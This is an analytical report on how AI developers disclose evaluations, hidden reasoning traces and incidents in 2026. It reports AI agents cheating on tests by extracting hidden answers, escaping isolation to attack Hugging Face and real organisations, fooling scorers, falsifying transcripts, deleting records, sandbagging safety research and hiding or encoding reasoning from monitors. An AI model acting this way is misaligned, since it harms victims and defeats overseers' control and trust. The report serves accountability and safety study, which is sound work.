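A system card is only as reliable as the scores in it. To check a score, an outsider has to repeat the test or at least know exactly how the developer ran it. The outsider therefore needs the test questions or a sample of them, the prompts and tools the developer gave the model, the number of attempts, the margin of error, the exact model version, and the amount of overlap between the test and the training data.

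These details can greatly change a result. A model that solves a task on 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, and a developer could truthfully report either figure. The margin of error matters most near a threshold. On a test of 100 questions, chance alone can easily move a score of 81% up or down by eight points. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on a virus task, just above Anthropic's 0.80 mark, but the small gap mattered little because the model scored higher on the other task. A developer that called a model safe because it scored 0.79 would need to give the margin of error.

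Developers have good reasons to keep some test questions private. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, and detailed questions about making a virus could help someone make one. A developer can publish harmless samples and let an outside evaluator see the rest.

### One result in detail

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats AI self-improvement as a dangerous capability. In June, METR (2026) published an outside test of GPT-5.6 Sol that is relevant to this capability. METR measured the model's "time horizon", which is roughly how many hours a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time.

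| What a reader needs | What METR's account gives |
|---|---|
| Test questions | None; it names the set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Prompts and tools | The name of the software that ran the model, but no prompts |
| Number of attempts | Not given |
| Margin of error | 95% confidence intervals |
| Model version | GPT-5.6 Sol; METR had both the final version and a "railfree" one |
| Overlap with training data | Not given |

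METR was unusually open about a problem with its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust, and a table that listed only "11.3 hours" would not have shown that.

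METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion depends to some extent on the company's own results.

### Overlap between training data and tests

Overlap between the training data and the test questions is the hardest item for outsiders to check, because they usually can't search the training data. Wan and colleagues found that no company in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index adequately disclosed this overlap, not even IBM, the top scorer. Simula's comparison showed that companies do differ, and some may have improved since the index.

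Overlap between test questions and training data makes a model look more capable than it is on a mathematics or coding benchmark. On a test of dangerous knowledge, it makes the model look more dangerous, so a developer that ignores the overlap at least errs towards caution. Overlap is more worrying on a test of good behaviour, because the model may have learned the right answers to the questions without behaving well elsewhere.

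The FMTI and Simula looked at whether outsiders could repeat the tests and found that developers don't document the other items much better. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) adds that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Better documentation of the published tests would not fix this, because outsiders can't repeat tests they don't know about.

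### Who chooses the evaluators, and what they see

Outside evaluators can see some of what the public can't, but developers usually choose them and set the terms. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that outside teams use their own methods. The GPT-5 tests covered risks including deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outsiders test a model before release. A company can also turn an evaluator down. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British government institute.

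Companies sometimes pay their evaluators too. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Critics have attacked some nonprofit evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*.

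Until recently, evaluators often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives three reasons why this is not enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Finally, a model may realise it is being tested. Apollo argues that no test of a final version could have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

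METR got wider access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' full reasoning traces, the text they generate while working towards an answer. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could include in the public report.

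More access does not guarantee a useful result, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). For example, METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning traces but still could not reliably measure its time horizon. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the field's independence.

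### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". In a document of 22 September, OpenAI also stressed the need to protect confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

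Evaluators set out their position on 18 September in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories. They asked for full editorial control and for openness about their methods, findings and access. They also wanted companies to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree. Under the letter's terms, an evaluator may accept payment that doesn't depend on its findings, but may not have other significant business with the company. This last condition is probably harder for a large consulting firm to meet than for a small nonprofit.

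Citing two people familiar with the talks, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

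The companies feared that embedded staff could take trade secrets to rivals. To prevent this, the parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say so when the cuts are large.

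Reuters relied on anonymous sources for its account of the negotiations, but Anthropic's reply confirms the most important point. A right to approve a report is a form of editorial control, even if temporary and limited to new evaluators. OpenAI's position is easier to reconcile with its promise, as long as the company removes only real secrets.

The fear of leaks is reasonable, since embedded staff may see training methods that are very valuable to a competitor. But it mostly justifies rules about where evaluators can work, and is a much weaker reason for a veto over their reports. A report could also reveal secrets, but a company can usually prevent that by removing specific details. This is harder when the secret is itself the evidence of risk. For example, if a training method taught a model to deceive, an evaluator might be unable to show this without describing the method. Another of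 Reuters' sources said that such overlaps can lead to arguments and redactions.

METR's work with OpenAI shows how much outside evaluation can depend on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says both sides understood this review as a check for confidential material, and that it did not change the post's conclusions or tone. But METR also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. According to Radar Digital, METR and Redwood Research did change some of the emphasis and tone of their August report on the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI commented.

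According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be setting the terms of their own safety rules. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that analyses the internal workings of models.

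Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and covers computing costs but does not pay Transluce. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version.

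The ban on publishing results about internal models is the more serious restriction. SB 53 does not require a public report on such models either, so Transluce could find a serious problem in one and the public might not learn of it until the model is released, if at all.

Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team is testing specific claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar design, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims.

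In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

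Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Still, evaluators can now tell readers when OpenAI has withheld something important. Transluce, for instance, will publish a record of the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. Readers won't learn what the missing evidence was, but knowing that it is missing lets them give a conclusion less weight.

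### AI Assurance Levels

Evaluations differ so much in access and independence that readers learn little from the word "independent". In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | How the auditor works | What an outsider could conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines mainly a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company | The system has the properties the auditor reports, if the company's information is accurate | Yes, the best of current practice |
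| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The company's wider safety practices support its claims, with fewer facts taken on trust | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted across systems, procedures and risks | Much the same, with more confidence, but the company could still have deceived the auditor | No |
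| AAL-4 | Checks thoroughly enough to detect serious deception | The company did not deceive the auditor about anything that would materially change the findings | No |

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol seems closest to AAL-1, because it covered one model and relied on some of OpenAI's own scores. METR's February to March assessment of four companies had some features of AAL-2, such as access to private information about internal monitoring. Neither evaluation could have ruled out that a company was hiding something.

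An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes the model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically if a key condition is no longer met. This would help when a developer changes a model after release but keeps its name.

A high level would not necessarily let the public see more. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors may publish redacted reports and give the full versions to boards and, in some cases, regulators. Readers would then have to trust the auditor instead of the company. To make that trust reasonable, they propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts prevent companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also propose an oversight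 body for the auditors, modelled on the one for financial auditors in the United States. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could be paid to do such audits, including Apollo, METR and Transluce, but these rules would constrain those organisations too.

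## Why do commercial models hide their reasoning?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI let METR read their models' full reasoning traces, but paying customers see at most a summary. A trace can contain calculations, abandoned attempts and guesses about what the user wants, so it is often the best available clue to why a model answered as it did.

### What happens when a model reasons

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for customers who connect their software to Claude through its API, explains that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It restates the problem, tries approaches, drops those that fail and checks intermediate results, then uses this text to write the answer. If the customer has asked to see the reasoning, a different model summarises it. Otherwise, the newest Claude models return no reasoning text.

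The customer receives an encrypted copy of Claude's full reasoning trace, which they can't decrypt, and sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. No setting returns the raw trace, and several recent models may refuse a request to repeat their reasoning in the answer.

Anthropic charges for every token of the full reasoning trace, even when the customer sees none of it. On some models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, customers can reduce reasoning but not turn it off. OpenAI and Google also charge for hidden reasoning, according to the billing rules quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025).

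Google's 2025 prices for Gemini 2.5 Flash show how this adds up. Output cost $2.50 per million tokens, reasoning included, according to a post on Google's developer forum, *Do thinkingBudget tokens count toward billed output in Gemini 2.5 Flash?* Another developer, in *Thinking Tokens Counted, but Billed as Non-Thinking*, reported 2,000 to 5,000 reasoning tokens per request on a preview version. A request with 4,000 reasoning tokens and a 400-token answer would cost:

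(4,000 + 400) × $2.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.011

The visible answer accounts for a tenth of a cent. A company that sent a million such requests would pay $11,000, including $10,000 for text it couldn't read. The ten-to-one ratio is realistic, since *CoIn* (2025) found that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by at least that much. Frontier reasoning models can cost about ten times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

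### How raw traces disappeared

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), OpenAI announced o1-preview, its first reasoning model. ChatGPT users saw a summary of the reasoning, while developers who used the API saw neither the reasoning nor a summary. By contrast, DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, showed its full reasoning to everyone.

Google and Anthropic also showed raw traces at first, but both replaced them with summaries during 2025. Anthropic made the change with Claude 4 in May, and an earlier version of its *Extended thinking* guide gives "preventing misuse" as the reason. Claude Opus 4.6 still returned summaries by default, but Opus 4.7 and later models return them only if the customer asks.

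Two security studies describe what OpenAI and Google return, although they tested models from before GPT-6 and Gemini 4 (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026; Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists what several other developers show, but its claim that Claude Opus 4 returns raw reasoning through the API contradicts Anthropic's documentation.

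| Developer and models | Weights | Reasoning shown | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Closed | None by default in the API; summary on request | November 2026 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 families | Closed | Summary at most | September 2026 |
| Google, Gemini 3 family | Closed | Summary at most | September 2026 |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | Open | Full trace | August 2026 |
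| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | Full trace | March 2026 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Open | Full trace | March 2026 |
| Mistral, Magistral | Open for some versions | Full trace | March 2026 |

Developers that release a model's weights have little choice. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and read every token it generates.

### The reasons companies give

OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding o1's reasoning traces, which Willison quotes in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. One was "competitive advantage". OpenAI also did not want to show users "an unaligned chain of thought", meaning reasoning it had not trained to follow its policies. Finally, it hoped to monitor traces for signs of manipulation, and argued that this would work only if the model had "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form".

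The worry about unsafe text has some support. Panfilov and colleagues used a security flaw, since fixed, to recover hidden traces from all three companies' models. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about why some cars are easy to steal but to answer only with advice for carmakers. The answer was harmless, but the hidden trace described weaknesses a thief could use. Much of that information is widely known, but a trace about a weapon could be much more dangerous. A company that showed every trace would have to filter the traces or train the model not to think about such topics.

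A company that trains a model to write acceptable traces also risks losing one of its best means of catching misbehaviour. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers penalised models for bad reasoning in their traces. The models kept cheating at their tasks but wrote traces that looked innocent. When researchers penalised particular strings of text, models learned to encode their reasoning instead.

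This is a strong argument against training the traces, but a weaker one against showing them. A company could publish raw traces and put up with embarrassing ones, though it would be under constant pressure to tidy them. A separate summariser avoids this pressure, because the company can polish the summary without changing how the main model reasons. But this does not explain why companies withhold the raw text from developers and researchers who want it.

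### Does hiding traces stop distillation?

Anthropic now mostly defends its restrictions as protection against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Reasoning traces make distillation easier because they show the intermediate steps, which a model can imitate directly instead of having to work out how to reach the final answers.

Reasoning traces do seem to be valuable for training other models. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), Panfilov and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on reasoning derived from GPT-5.4 mini. It scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.4% after training on the answers alone. The researchers did not have the real traces, so they trained another model to reconstruct approximate ones from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. The experiment is therefore also evidence that a company can hide its traces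 and still lose much of their value.

Javaheri and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained one copy of a small model on full traces and another on traces that a weak model had rebuilt from summaries and answers. The second copy did worse at first, but the gap almost disappeared after they trained both copies with reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many problems and rewards correct answers. They got similar results when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini were the models to imitate.

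The experiments covered only mathematics, and the copies had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Full traces might matter more for a large model doing long coding tasks. But the experiments also left out reinforcement learning, which a serious rival would almost certainly use, so they probably overstate how much protection hiding the traces provides.

According to Javaheri and colleagues, Anthropic's own test left it out. The company trained base models on real transcripts to see how much its defences reduced the benefit of that training. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a clear reduction for coding and cyberattack skills and mixed results for biology. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. For Fable 5, the defences also included paraphrasing some of the visible text that the model produces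 between uses of its tools, which customers used to receive intact.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that newer methods had cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. A Reuters story published in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), attributes the drop to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. If the figure holds up, it is the best evidence that such restrictions work. But it measures only how much text rivals took, and the experiments with summaries suggest that rivals can learn a lot from less revealing text. *RECAST* (2026) found that earlier extraction methods no longer worked on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and instead reconstructs approximate reasoning traces from answers alone.

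There is good reason to think that rivals want the reasoning traces. In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory on distillation lists the extraction of reasoning among the companies' advanced tactics. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* also describes attempts by Moonshot to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces.

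The same documents suggest that rivals want more than reasoning traces. The agencies also describe companies copying skills such as customer service and image creation, and using older models such as GPT-4o, which does not write a reasoning trace before it answers. In February, Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges by Chinese labs across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, and Anthropic listed MiniMax's targets as coding and tool use. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes another method, in which a distiller asks a model to grade other answers and explain its grading.

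The campaigns also continued through 2025 and into 2026, after the American companies had begun hiding traces. The advisory's three main recommendations are to detect suspicious use, subtly alter answers for suspected distillers, and share intelligence between companies. None of them is to hide reasoning from ordinary customers. Altering answers could reduce transparency, because an honest customer mistaken for a distiller might get worse answers without knowing it.

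The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original versions of both. The agencies may mean later versions.

Distillation is a commercial threat, and hiding raw reasoning traces probably makes it slower and more expensive. But there is only weak evidence that hiding them prevents a determined rival from copying a model's abilities, particularly when the company still provides a detailed summary.

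### What summaries leave out

Anthropic tells customers that its summaries of Claude's reasoning preserve the key ideas. Outsiders could rarely check this until Panfilov and colleagues recovered the hidden text, which contained details that the summaries left out, some of them important.

In one case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a geometry problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The summary describes the model solving the problem with the law of cosines, but the recovered trace begins, "This is a known AIME problem. Answer 60." The model had stated the correct answer before trying to solve the problem. The researchers found many unfaithful summaries, although they were not looking for them.

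The trace contained a direct sign that the problem overlapped with the model's training data, but the summary left it out. A reader of the summary would have credited the model with solving the problem, when it may have remembered the answer.

Panfilov and colleagues also found GPT-5 reasoning in clipped, broken language that was hard to follow. A fluent summary of such text makes the reasoning look more orderly than it was. Their examples show that a summary can mislead on the points an overseer most needs to know. However, these incidental findings don't show how common misleading summaries are, and the researchers could not confirm that they had recovered every word correctly. The same summaries may still contain enough mathematics for a rival to train on.

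Hidden traces also make it harder to fix mistakes. A developer whose software agent goes wrong needs to know whether the agent misread the instructions, trusted a bad source or made an arithmetic error. *When the Chain Breaks* presents a tool for finding such errors. The tool can work from a summary that has enough steps, but its analysis is less detailed than with a raw trace.

Encrypting the reasoning also creates a less obvious privacy risk. Developers sometimes publish records of their sessions with AI agents after removing passwords and personal details, but they can't remove these from the encrypted traces. Panfilov and colleagues decoded traces from 6,708 public sessions and found at least one real sensitive item in 328 of them. The items included passwords and the keys that software uses to log in to other services. Some did not appear in the visible conversation. The companies have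 blocked that decoding method, and Anthropic now ties the encrypted traces of several recent models to the customer's account.

Researchers who want to study how frontier models reason must now either rely on access that companies grant to a few evaluators or study open-weight models. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that companies consider showing the raw reasoning traces of older models, which would let many more people look for problems. Distillation is a weaker reason to hide these traces, because a rival would gain less from copying an outdated model.

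### Can customers audit hidden tokens?

The API reports how many reasoning tokens each response used, but customers can't count them. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls it "token inflation" when a provider increases the number of hidden tokens to raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer. A provider could charge for tokens that the model never generated. It could also pad the trace with irrelevant text, which even an exact count would not reveal. A full audit therefore has to check whether the hidden text contributed to the answer.

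Researchers have proposed two main approaches to checking charges for hidden reasoning. In *CoIn*, a trusted third party checks the provider's token count and looks for fabricated reasoning without showing the trace to the customer. This requires the provider's cooperation. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* presents PALACE, which estimates from the question and answer how many tokens the model should have used. Customers can use this method without the trace, but an estimate is much better at catching a bill that is several times too high than one that is 10% too high. In the earlier example, a 10% overstatement of hidden tokens would add $1,000 to the bill.

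*Token Inflation* (2026) found that a dishonest provider could fool existing audits, largely because auditors rely on evidence that the provider supplies or influences. For example, a provider could raise PALACE's estimates by rewriting answers or corrupting the data used to train the estimator. The finding is not evidence that any company has overcharged.

The security flaw also gave outsiders a rare chance to check real counts. On 120 programming problems, Panfilov and colleagues found that the length of the recovered traces closely matched the reported number of reasoning tokens for most inputs. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI were inventing large numbers of tokens on those problems. But the providers' own systems produced both counts, and the comparison can't rule out padding. Outsiders can no longer repeat the comparison with the same method.

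### The limits of a raw trace

Even a complete trace may not show what determined the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) warns that longer or more polished reasoning can leave out the computation that mattered. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* finds that models often reach the right answer to school mathematics problems through invalid reasoning, especially on harder ones.

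*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a monitor may detect cheating from a model's reasoning trace even if nobody has shown that the trace reflects the model's computation. A company that cites its models' reasoning as a safeguard should therefore say whether its monitors receive the raw text or a summary, and how often they detect the behaviour they target.

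## How do developers disclose incidents?

OpenAI had software that checked its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on the tests during which its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Outsiders know about this gap in monitoring because OpenAI chose to publish it. American AI laws did not require OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta to tell the public about any of the break-ins their models carried out during tests.

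### Three kinds of incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or gets past a control meant to prevent harm. Customers cause some incidents by misusing a model, and companies describe selected cases in threat intelligence reports. Other incidents are security breaches at the developer, such as the theft of model weights or customer data. Sometimes the model does something harmful that nobody asked for.

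One incident can fall into more than one category. In March 2026 a Meta engineer asked an internal AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted a reply on a company forum without permission. A second employee followed its advice, which exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorised staff for nearly two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said nobody had misused user data. The public learned of it from the news outlet The Information, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

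### How the summer incidents became public

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not yet know which model was responsible, as Willison recounts. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack while taking a test of hacking skills with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI's first post was short, and critics asked for more detail. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that Helen Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. A week later, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its post, Fortune (2026) reported. In one of them, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services. OpenAI published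 its full 37-page technical report on 26 August, alongside a 91-page outside investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

By then the account had become less favourable to OpenAI. Its models had first gained unauthorised internet access on 26 May, during training, and an internal team had noticed such access by the end of the month. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident because the agents had crashed an internal server. The leaders handling the incident did not know that agents were using the server to exchange messages, so staff repaired the server and restarted the tests. The attack on Hugging Face began within days. OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed.

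OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The models were doing simulated hacking exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Their instructions wrongly stated that they had no internet access. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

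On 9 September Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found them only while gathering material for METR to investigate. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When victims heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
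| OpenAI: unauthorised internet access in training | From 26 May | Late May, by one team | – | August |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI made contact by 21 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

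Most of the delay came before the companies recognised what had happened. Anthropic took three days to start notifying the first three victims and six to tell the public, but the earliest of those intrusions had happened about three months earlier. The January case took about eight months to become public. OpenAI told the public a day after it linked its models to Hugging Face, but nearly two months after its models first got online without permission.

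Meta announced on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked another company during a test, after a configuration error by its testing partner (Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026)). The partner was again Irregular, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, found on 28 July that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise. It published its findings on 4 August, Cyber Daily reported.

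Developers have not voluntarily disclosed every incident. According to Mission Local, Reuters in September linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that a developer that reports no incidents may still have had some. Meta was among the companies that had reported nothing when the article was published in July. In November, OpenAI volunteered an unfavourable finding in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), which reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing that it had done so.

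### Anthropic's revised explanation

In July Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic reasoned that the models had been told they were offline, so they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

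In September Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and partly to recklessness. It concedes that it should not have relied only on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The new explanation rests on experiments in which researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public code library, continued its attack when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when they made this unmistakable. The newest model had originally decided to stop, but that decision looked less reassuring after it kept attacking in most of the repeated runs.

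Anthropic also revised its account of the damage. The July post reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had extracted login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. According to the September assessment, the model had also deleted records.

Anthropic says it limited its first analysis so that it could disclose quickly. That was reasonable, since victims needed to secure their systems and a company can correct an early report. But its early explanation was also the one that reflected better on its models. A first report is more reliable when it describes what happened without settling on a cause.

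### What METR could investigate

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, to study how its models had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

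Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had written in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. The agents had also researched how to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small.

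OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and so excluded the warnings in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded OpenAI's response to the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that it remained an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". OpenAI's account of the missed warnings is frank, but no outsider has published a check of it.

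OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. The amount of evidence may have been a bigger problem. Wijk and colleagues could not read it all, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

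METR's agreement with Anthropic looks broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, and Anthropic said it would extend the term for as long as METR thought necessary. METR appears not to have published any results by early December.

### Which incidents developers must report to California

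SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) materialises and causes harm.
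3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report can be brief, giving the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

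Under this definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights, however dangerous the model, unless someone was hurt as a result. While the bill was before the legislature, a press release on the California State Senate website gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. The final law covers these events only if they cause the listed harms or involve deception.

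| Event in 2026 | Death, injury or $1 billion in damage | Deception to subvert the developer's controls | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
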